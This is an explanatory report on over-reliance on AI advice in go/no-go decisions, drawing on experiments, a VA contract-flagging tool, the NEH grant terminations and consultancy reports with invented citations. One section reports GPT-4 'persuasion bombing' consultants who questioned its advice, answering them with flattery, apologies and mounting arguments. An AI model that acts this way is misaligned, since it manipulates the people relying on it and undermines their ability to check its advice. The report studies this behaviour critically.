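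Counting how often people agree with wrong advice would exaggerate over-reliance, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. *From Text to Trust* (2025) therefore also calculated how often participants who never saw the advice happened to match it. Other studies record a first answer and count how many people switch to the tool's. For numbers, researchers use the weight of advice:

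(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a director first gives Marlow a 60% chance of success, then reads 90% in the report and settles on 78%, the report's estimate has a weight of 0.6. The change also takes the director past the 70% threshold, from no-go to go. Whether this is over-reliance depends on Marlow's true chance of success, which nobody knows.

### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

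In *Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) tested about 300 managers and executives. Each saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast. Çelebi (2025) reports the results in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*.

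| | After consulting ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the forecast | up $5.11 | down $2.20 |
| Forecasts with decimals, taken as a sign of overconfidence | more common | less common |
| Accuracy compared with the first forecast | worse | better |

Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer several explanations. The version of ChatGPT had no live market data and probably projected Nvidia's past rise into the future. Its detailed, confident answers impressed the managers and may have left them feeling that they knew everything relevant. People often get nervous when they look at a steep price chart, which a model does not. People in a group also don't want to look naive by making an extreme forecast.

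The experiment compared only the two kinds of consultation, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Separate evidence supports the first explanation. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models project recent trends too far, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse, and that the models' forecasts are too optimistic on average.

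The change in the forecasts is stronger evidence than the change in accuracy. Random assignment makes it likely that the type of consultation caused the two groups to move in opposite directions. But the effect on accuracy depends on the later share price. Raising a forecast by $5.11 reduces the error if the price ends more than about $2.56 above the original forecast, and increases it if the price ends lower. If Nvidia's share price had risen sharply that month, the same conversations with ChatGPT could have made the managers' forecasts more accurate. Managers who forecast the same share for the same month are scored against the same price, so 300 managers provide far fewer than 300 independent tests of accuracy.

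Decimals in a price forecast are also a rough measure of overconfidence, because a manager who copied $142.37 from a chatbot's reply would count as overconfident even with little faith in the figure. Asking managers for a price range and checking how often the actual price fell inside it would have been a better measure.

The managers also had no folder of documents to read, so the experiment does not show how they would have used a report on 200 files. But it suggests that a director could become more optimistic about Marlow just from discussing it with a model, which would matter most if the director's estimate was already close to 70%.

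### Consultants, interviews and a spreadsheet

An older experiment came closer to an acquisition review because participants had to combine different kinds of evidence. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested 758 consultants at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The working paper appeared in September 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

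About half of the consultants did product development tasks for a fictional shoe company, which were well suited to GPT-4. Those with access to the model completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced results that graders rated more than 40% higher.

The other half had to recommend which of an invented company's clothing brands deserved investment. They received notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what its figures meant, and anyone who combined both sources carefully would choose a different brand from the one GPT-4 tended to recommend.

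| Group | Consultants who chose the right brand |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70% |
| GPT-4 after training in how to prompt it | 60% |

On average, the consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. Yet graders who scored the quality of the written recommendations separately from their correctness gave higher marks to the consultants who had used GPT-4, including those who had chosen the wrong brand. A board that judged a report on Marlow by how well it was argued could therefore prefer the worse advice.

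The training was an overview of prompting techniques, with videos and documents. The group that received it did worst, perhaps because learning to use the model made people trust it more. But with roughly 125 people per group, a ten-point gap between the two GPT-4 groups would appear by chance about one time in ten, so it is safer to conclude only that the training did not protect the consultants. The training taught them how to get answers from the model, which is a different skill from checking those answers against interviews.

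The 19 points measure how much harm a model does to business decisions when it fails, not how often it does harm, because the researchers deliberately chose a task on which GPT-4 would fail. Suppose a tool raises the share of right decisions by 5 points on ordinary deals and lowers it by 19 on deals that mislead it. It then does more harm than good once misleading deals exceed 5/24, or about 21%, of the total. Nobody knows what share of acquisitions would mislead a model, and that share has probably changed since 2023, because current models are much better than GPT-4 at combining text and figures. A newer model would make fewer such mistakes, but a consultant who trusts its report may be no better at catching the ones that remain.

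### Arguing with the model in the chat

A follow-up study examined what happened when consultants in the clothing task tried to check GPT-4's advice. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that the study logged 4,339 prompts and that 72 consultants questioned the model's output or pushed back against it. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the total at 244 consultants, which suggests that only about three in ten challenged the model in the chat. Some of the others may have checked its work in the spreadsheet or the interview notes.

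When a consultant challenged GPT-4's original recommendation, the model usually kept it and defended it at greater length. Its first replies added statistics and other supporting detail. If the consultant persisted, the replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, and after further questions they used a wider range of arguments. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing". One reply contained an apology for the confusion, followed by a statement that the financial data was missing.

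Models tend to give in when a user objects, but GPT-4 kept its conclusion while agreeing with much of what the consultants wrote. If a model defends good and bad advice alike, or abandons both, its reply to an objection is poor evidence of whether the advice was sound. A director who suspects that Marlow's report mixes up two companies in the Harrow group would learn more by opening the side letter than by asking the tool whether it is sure.

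Downes, a commentator on educational technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the case has a correct answer. The first objection is fair, since developers have changed how their models respond to criticism. The second is weaker, because 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the brand that the researchers considered right, which would be surprising if the evidence did not favour that brand. A more serious limit is that counting persuasive tactics does not measure how many consultants changed their minds because of them. Some who accepted the advice may have run out of time.

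### Pass or fail, with and without an explanation

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a real go/no-go decision at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. In it, 228 people (72 experts and 156 volunteers from the programme's community) screened 48 proposals for a health challenge and decided whether each was good enough for the next round. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or the same kind of recommendation with a written explanation.

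Screeners who saw GPT-4's advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. When GPT-4 recommended failing one on objective grounds, meaning facts a screener could verify, adding an explanation made no significant difference to how often screeners followed the advice. When the grounds were a matter of judgement, screeners followed advice with an explanation 12 percentage points more often than advice without one. Experts were as susceptible as the volunteers.

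Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time, compared with 54% for those who didn't see it, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone. The advice therefore changed at least 21 of every 100 decisions, nearly half of the 46 on which screeners would otherwise have disagreed with the model.

Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in a revised version of the study, recommendations without an explanation improved the screeners' decisions, while those with an explanation did not. Screeners who read the explanations were especially likely to follow advice to reject, and they turned down substantially more proposals that a panel of experts would have advanced. The earlier conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage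 Innovations*, had reported that both kinds of advice improved on unaided screening. Both versions found that explanations made screeners more likely to follow the advice without making their decisions better than advice alone did, so that finding is more secure than the claim that explained advice has no benefit.

A fluent explanation can persuade because it resembles the reasons a careful expert would give. But the model produces both the verdict and the explanation by generating likely text, so a plausible reason doesn't prove that anyone examined the case. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) also found that written explanations made people rely more on AI, even when it was wrong, and did not improve accuracy.

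GPT-4's explanations gave reasons for a verdict, whereas a receipt lets the reader open the passage and reach a different one. This result therefore does not count against receipts. Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse movements and found that screeners who clicked more while considering a rejection on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly when it came with an explanation. They may have noticed the errors by reading more closely, though some may have already disagreed and clicked more to find support for their view.

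The harm from the extra rejections depends on the decision. In an early screening round, passing a weak proposal only leads to another review, while rejecting a strong one may end it. For Marlow, buying a bad company loses 14 million and passing up a good one forgoes 6 million, so the buyer would still gain if a cautious tool blocked one bad purchase and two good ones. In *Did AI Get It Right?*, MIT Solve considers letting AI filter out the weaker applications in future, with safeguards for good ones, but says it is not ready to use the model's explanations in feedback to applicants.

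The experiment used the judgement of four experts as its standard. It did not measure real outcomes, so nobody knows whether the proposals the experts favoured would have improved anyone's health. GPT-4 gave advice on single applications, which are much shorter than a data room.

### Experiments in which the help worked

Results are better in experiments where the model helps people understand the evidence. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* describes two surveys in which Kim and colleagues gave participants either transcripts of companies' earnings calls or AI summaries of them. Summaries matched to the reader's knowledge improved forecasts of the next year's earnings by 18% for sophisticated investors and 7% for others. Earnings calls are long, so someone who would have skimmed the transcript probably absorbs more from a good summary.

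However, part of the gain might come from hindsight. The transcripts dated from 2010 to 2022, so the model's training data may have included what happened next at some of the 200 companies, and the model may have emphasised whatever turned out to matter.

In *From Text to Trust*, participants made decisions with advice from one AI model and written analysis from a language model. One group saw analysis that an algorithm chose to suit each case, and it had the highest average accuracy on both types of task. In the MIT Solve experiment, by contrast, the explanations always supported the verdict. This difference suggests that what people are shown matters as much as whether they are shown anything.

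In *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues gave 374 people a chatbot, a search engine or no extra source while they made investment decisions with real money at stake. Those with the chatbot were more likely than the other two groups to enter the stock market and stay in it, but they also sought more confirmation of what they already believed. Entering the market can be a sound choice for someone who would otherwise leave savings idle, but a chatbot that supplies supporting arguments on request is more dangerous for a manager who already wants to buy Marlow.

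People with AI do not reliably do better than people without it. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) describes disappointing results when researchers gave AI to radiologists and people checking facts. Like managers who decide with a model's help, these people had to combine their own reading of a case with the model's, though they were not making business decisions.

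### Ways to present the advice

Many firms would start by asking the director to make a judgement before opening the report. The managers in the Nvidia experiment made a forecast before using ChatGPT, and it still changed their forecasts. Because all of them did this, the experiment has no comparison group to show whether writing down a first forecast reduced the effect. A written first forecast does make the effect visible. If Marlow's director writes down 60% beforehand and wants to write 78% afterwards, a colleague can ask which document accounts for the 18-point increase.

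*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which designs that prompted people to think more carefully reduced over-reliance, but participants liked those designs less. A vendor that picks features by customer satisfaction might therefore remove the ones that reduce over-reliance.

Studies of showing people a model's uncertainty have conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which showing uncertainty helped people recognise unreliable advice and deliberate more. *Is That Clear?* reports that people relied less on answers in which the model expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure". But in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more often than they did without marks. When the marks showed the uncertainty of relations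 stated in an answer, people agreed about as often as without marks but checked outside sources less, possibly because they thought the marks meant the answer had already been checked.

The form of the warning therefore seems to matter, as does its accuracy. A tool that gives 98% confidence for almost every answer, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Sánchez's audit, will seldom warn the director. A tool that marks every answer as uncertain may make people reject its good advice too. So an experiment that reports only a fall in reliance doesn't show whether decisions improved.

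There is less direct evidence for showing managers counter-arguments. Okoone reports that the researchers in the MIT Solve study propose showing reasons to accept a proposal alongside reasons to reject it, but they have not yet tested the idea. *Is That Clear?* cites the closest evidence, an experiment in which questions designed to make users reason about an answer helped them spot flawed claims. For Marlow, such a question might be "What would have to be true for the 38% of revenue to be safe?" Walsh reports a suggestion that companies use a second model to criticise the first, but the second model may make the same errors, and its objections could be as fluent and unfounded as the original advice.

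Talking to colleagues is the only one of these remedies that the Nvidia experiment tested directly on managers, and it improved their forecasts. But the managers who talked to colleagues did not use ChatGPT. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend using both, with the model's answer as a starting point for debate, which no group in the experiment did. If all the directors have read the same report before they meet, they may repeat its mistakes to one another. It would be safer for at least one of them to read the main contracts first and the tool's recommendation last.

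None of this works if nobody has a reason to check. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile to them. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a theoretical model in which improving the tool weakens the incentive to check. If the tool's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a lawyer must check ten times as many reports to find one error, so a bonus for each error found would have to be ten times as large to reward the same effort. A firm can instead reward the checking itself. It could tell reviewers that they will occasionally receive a report from a past deal with a known mistake in it, and record how many of these mistakes they catch.

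## Deployed tools, reported errors and surveys

In an experiment, a manager works on a case that the researchers chose and can score. Once a tool is in daily use, the cases are real, and outsiders learn about its errors from its developers, journalists, courts or surveys of its users. These sources provide a lot of information about how such tools fail, but seldom about how often the decisions were right.

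### Funding claims in Portugal

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes two tools built on GPT-4o that Portuguese reviewers had used for more than three months. One supports a programme that pays households back for energy-saving improvements such as new windows and solar panels. The programme received about 80,000 claims with an average of 11 documents each, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items per claim. The tool reads the invoices and certificates and compares them with the claimant's form. It marks an item "No Verification Needed" if they agree and "Manual Check" if they don't, but people still make every decision.

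The average time to evaluate a claim fell by more than 20%, which shortened the whole evaluation by more than two months. The paper also describes the gain as a 20.1% rise in productivity, which would mean the time per claim fell by only 17%. Either would be a large saving for a tool that costs about nine cents per claim.

The team checked about 7,000 items from 200 claims and found 88% of them correct. Most of the errors were minor, such as misspellings and false alarms. The most harmful error is a missed discrepancy, because it leads the reviewer to skip the item. Marques and colleagues call such errors rare, but the programme is large enough for them to add up. At the test's rate of 35 items per claim, 80,000 claims contain 2.8 million items, and one missed discrepancy per thousand items would leave 2,800 unchecked.

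The team prioritized avoiding false alarms because they took up the reviewers' time. Marlow's buyer would instead want to prioritize catching every side letter, because missing one could cost 14 million, while a false alarm takes a lawyer a few minutes.

Nobody measured whether the right households were paid. The closest measure is the share of applicants who appealed, which fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after the tool was introduced. Marques and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes. They may be right, but the evaluation was already under way when the tool was introduced, so the reviewers had also gained practice. Households that wrongly received money have no reason to appeal, so appeals can reveal false no-gos but not false gos. Marlow's buyer, by contrast, would discover only the false gos.

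### When reviewers keep the model's summary

The other Portuguese tool is closer to an acquisition review. It supports decisions on applications of more than 50 pages from companies that want public money to expand abroad. GPT-4o summarises each application, looks for inconsistencies and suggests scores for some sections. The model receives only the sections that reviewers consider relevant and has no access to government databases or the company's earlier applications.

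Marques and colleagues compared the model's summaries with the reviewers' own. The similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.77 for 50 past applications that reviewers had summarised without the tool and 0.99 for 11 new applications that they reviewed with it. Measures of shared wording rose from below 0.35 to above 0.9.

The paper presents this as better alignment, but wording that close suggests the reviewers mostly kept the model's text. If the summary left out a serious risk and the reviewer didn't notice, the similarity would still be close to 1. The measure therefore shows how much the reviewers relied on the summaries, but provides almost no evidence of whether the summaries were good.

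A test on 764 past applications is more informative because the reviewers had worked without AI. It compared GPT-4o's view of which planned activities qualified for funding with the decisions of eight reviewers. Agreement ranged from 58% to 85% and averaged about 78%, weighted by the number of applications. However, the reviewers had accepted about 94% of the activities. If agreement is the simple share of matching decisions, a rule that accepts everything would have matched each reviewer more often than the model did.

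The reviewers could have been wrong, so the model may sometimes have been right to be stricter. But the result is still a good reason to leave the decision with people.

### A list of contracts to cancel

Public bodies have also used language models to decide what to stop paying for. In early 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former soldiers, had 30 days to review its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending, wrote a tool for this review within two days of starting work. He had no experience in government or health care. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts the tool had flagged, and published its findings in June 2025.

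The tool used older OpenAI models and worked in two passes. The first extracted details such as the contract number and total value. The second classified the contract as "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that could be cancelled, or not, based mainly on whether it directly supported patient care. Both passes covered only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, or about 2,500 words, according to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts. If Marlow's buyer used such a tool, it would miss any clause after the first few pages of a contract.

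Errors occurred at several stages. During extraction, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of more than $37 billion, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were in a public database, so this step didn't need a model, and counting repeated values would have exposed the mistake.

The tool also flagged contracts for internet service as several steps removed from patient care. The model followed its instructions, but they did not specify which support services the hospitals depend on, such as an internet connection.

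In another case, the model found none of the contract details and marked every field "not found". It still recommended cancelling the contract, on the assumption that it was for administrative support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. Liu and colleagues found the same failure to abstain in simulated office work. The case also shows that marking a missing figure "not found" doesn't help if the next stage ignores the label.

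Lavingia and colleagues had revised the prompt after looking at earlier results. As far as ProPublica could tell, all the clarifications based on past errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Correcting only one type of error biases a tool towards one answer. If Marlow's buyer changed the prompt after every deal it regretted missing, but not after bad deals the tool had approved, the tool would gradually recommend more purchases.

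### What happened to the flagged contracts

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia gave the list to VA employees, with the flagged contracts at the top. He told ProPublica that no contract was ended without human review. The department said that contracting experts and senior staff review each decision several times. According to Lavingia, VA staff also corrected the errors in the contract values.

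ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one for maintaining a gene sequencer used to develop cancer treatments. This overlap does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations. The department said it had cancelled nearly 600 of its 76,000 contracts. If it had chosen them at random, about 16 of the 2,000 flagged contracts would have been cancelled.

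Two dozen is a minimum, and the full number could be much higher. Democratic members of the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancellations, and lawmakers complained that the department's own lists were incomplete and inaccurate, as ProPublica reported. The tool may have had a large influence on the cancellations or almost none. Its recommendations also have no known error rate, because nobody has published a review of all 2,000 to determine which contracts the hospitals needed.

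### One question for every grant

*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) gives a fuller account of a similar screening. It describes how DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants, worth more than $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in May 2026 that the terminations were unlawful.

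The agency's staff had rated its grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and similar topics, which the new administration did not want to fund. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to end. Fox entered a short description of each grant and asked whether it related "at all" to DEI. The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason, all within 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither Fox nor a colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the grant applications.

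ChatGPT answered yes for a project to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany because the restoration would celebrate the period's architecture and culture. It also flagged recordings of Boston Pops concerts, because sharing them would spread cultural heritage, and a whaling museum whose description contained the word "inclusive".

The wording of the question partly explains these answers. Almost any humanities project relates to culture, and "at all" means that even a slight connection counts. A yes-or-no answer also gives a passing mention the same weight as a project's main purpose. At Marlow, a buyer who asked "Does this show any risk at all?" about each document would get a yes for nearly every contract and learn little about the deal.

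McMahon suggests another cause, that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the user was looking for reasons to say yes. The opinion cites no test of this. An easy test would be to ask ChatGPT whether each project is unrelated to DEI, and count how many projects get a yes to both this question and the original one.

ChatGPT's answers may have mattered more as stated reasons for canceling grants than as a way of choosing them. About 1,477 grants were on the cancellation lists, and DOGE spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under the previous administration. The court counted 1,057 grants that DOGE canceled solely because it had identified them as related to DEI, using both ChatGPT's answers and staff ratings. Roughly 420 other grants were on the lists though not identified this way, so a "no" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant.

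Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, asked DOGE to continue funding projects where the stated reason showed no link to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. A tool with perfect answers would not have changed their refusal, because the people in charge had already decided to end nearly everything.

### False citations in published reports

Some of the best-documented errors are in reports that consultancies publish to attract clients. Constantin (2026) reports in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* that the accounting and consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026, after several organisations said its claims about their use of AI were untrue. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, all the organisations named in the false claims disputed them, and the *Financial Times* confirmed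 the errors.

GPTZero, a company with a tool for finding invented citations, uncovered the problem. According to the accounting news site Going Concern, GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for case studies, that the tool mixed up sources and exaggerated claims, and that nobody at KPMG checked them. This is a guess about what happened inside KPMG. KPMG said it expects staff to validate content and verify sources.

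GPTZero also flagged four PwC Middle East reports from 2024 to 2026 for fake footnotes and claims that nobody could verify, according to the OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026). The OECD labels the summary in this entry as AI-generated.

None of these reports was a go/no-go recommendation, so they don't show that either firm gave a client bad advice on a deal. They could still affect a deal, though. KPMG's report was public for about eight months from October 2025 before its withdrawal, and GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns that people and AI systems repeat the errors in such reports because the firms are well regarded.

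Suppose Marlow's seller adds a consultancy's market study to the data room, and the study gives an invented source for its claim that pump sales grow by 9% a year. The seller has not tampered with anything. The tool quotes the 9% correctly and cites the right page, so its report would pass an audit that only compares claims with the documents in the folder. Someone would have to look up the study's own source to find the error.

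### Why the known errors are the ones outsiders could check

Outsiders learned of each of these cases in a different way.

| Case | How outsiders learned of it | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese funding tools | The developers published a paper | Whether the funding decisions were right |
| VA contracts | A source gave reporters the code and the list | How many cancellations the list caused |
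| Humanities grants | A court made the government hand over more documents | How many grants would have survived without ChatGPT |
| KPMG report | Anyone could look up the footnotes | How the false claims got into the text |

The VA did not disclose that it had used AI to help choose the contracts, as the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) points out. In the grants case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. The use of ChatGPT came to light only after McMahon ordered a fuller record and the government produced about 3,700 more documents. Neither case would have appeared in any count of AI errors without a source in the first and a lawsuit in the second.

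The number of errors the public knows about is roughly

*N* × *e* × *v*,

where *N* is the number of reports, *e* is the share with a serious error and *v* is the chance that such an error becomes public. Suppose consultancies publish 10,000 reports, 1% of them have a serious error, and outsiders discover a fifth of those errors. The public then knows of 20. Suppose companies also produce 10,000 confidential acquisition reports, of which 5% have a serious error, but only one error in 500 becomes public. The public knows of one. The known cases would suggest that published reports are 20 times worse, although the acquisition reports go wrong five times as often.

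Some kinds of error are also more likely to be publicised. According to *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero found the KPMG report with an automated search for invented citations. Such a search would miss a report that cites genuine sources but reaches a wrong conclusion. Journalists are also more interested in a flagged ceiling lift than in a loan balance that is off by a tenth. At Marlow, errors like the wrong loan balance are probably the greater danger, because they look reasonable.

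Yearly incident counts can also mislead. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, includes the KPMG case, in which the report's errors were found months after publication. If a count dates such cases by publication, its figures for recent months will be too low because some errors have not yet been found, and incidents may appear to be falling when they are not.

Public cases are still useful for checking a firm's own tool. The prompts, the outputs and in one case sworn testimony are available, so a firm can see how a tool went wrong and test its own for the same fault. In an afternoon, it could find out whether its tool reads contracts to the end, what the tool recommends when every field is empty, and whether one value appears suspiciously often.

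### What surveys of users can measure

Surveys can cover errors that never became public, but they record only what respondents noticed, remember and are willing to report.

Among the Portuguese reviewers, experienced users of the household tool often reported time savings of up to 40%, about twice the measured average. Both figures could be right, since the tool may have helped those users more than others. Some of the other reviewers lost confidence in the tool after seeing mostly minor errors. Marques and colleagues could compare these opinions with recorded evaluation times, but surveys across many firms usually lack such records.

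Consider an invented survey in which 30% of 1,000 finance managers answer yes to the question "Has an AI error reached one of your clients in the past year?" It would be wrong to conclude that 30% of AI reports contain errors. If each firm sends its clients *n* reports a year, and each report has an independent chance *e* of containing an error that someone later notices, the share of firms with at least one is

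1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each firm had 200 reports a year, an error rate of about one report in 560 would mean that 30% of firms had such an error. With 20 reports a year, the rate would have to be about one in 57. The same survey result therefore fits error rates that differ tenfold, and the formula covers only errors that someone noticed.

A high figure can result from careful checking, because firms that check their reports carefully find more errors than firms that don't. Several managers at one firm may report the same incident. The word "error" covers both a misspelled name and a missed guarantee, and a manager may not know whether a mistake came from the model or from a colleague who edited the text. A sponsor that sells software for checking AI output has an interest in a question that produces a high figure.

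Questions about safeguards have a similar weakness. If 60% of firms said they used one model to check another, that would show how common the practice is, but not how many errors it catches. Measuring the errors caught requires tests with known answers, and in those tests the second model often accepted claims that people had rejected.

A survey is more useful when it collects counts: how many reports a manager sent last month, how many of those someone checked against the sources, and how many of the checked reports had an error that could have changed the decision. These counts would give a rough error rate for the checked reports. Few managers could give them from memory, so the firm would have to keep a log.

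### Who answers for the decision

In the grants case, the government's lawyers argued that ChatGPT, not the government, had classified the projects. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. McMahon ruled that the terminations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. The ruling did not depend on how accurate ChatGPT was.

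Although the termination letters carried McDonald's name, the court concluded that the real decision-makers were Fox and Cavanaugh, who controlled the lists and overruled the chairman's objections. DOGE staff wrote and sent the letters and typed McDonald's signature. McDonald did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT and could not explain why some grants had survived.

The ruling concerns a government agency and the US Constitution, so it doesn't determine whether a company director who relied on a faulty report would be liable to shareholders. But the director who signs for Marlow could be in much the same position as McDonald, having put their name to a decision without knowing how the recommendation was made.

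The case also relies on the rule that a US court reviewing a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act needs the whole record, meaning everything the decision-makers considered directly or indirectly. The prompts and answers that informed a decision therefore belong in that record. Marlow's buyer could voluntarily keep the same material: the model version, the question, the files the model opened, its answer, and any changes people made, with their reasons.

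Human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewers lack time or authority. Many VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decision to end a contract. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia's tool existed, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract. One email limited them to 255 characters, which is too few to explain a complicated service to someone who has never worked in a hospital.

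A firm can log overruled recommendations to check whether its human review is genuine. In the grants case, neither Fox nor the government could name a single instance in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and kept the grant. Suppose Marlow's buyer uses a tool that is right 80% of the time, and its directors overrule half of the wrong recommendations. They should then overrule at least one recommendation in ten on average. At that rate, only about one in 200 logs of 50 cases would contain no overruled recommendations. If the firm's log contains none, the directors are probably catching far fewer mistakes than the firm believes, or the tool is much more accurate than it thought. The firm could find out which by checking a few of the 50 reports against their sources.
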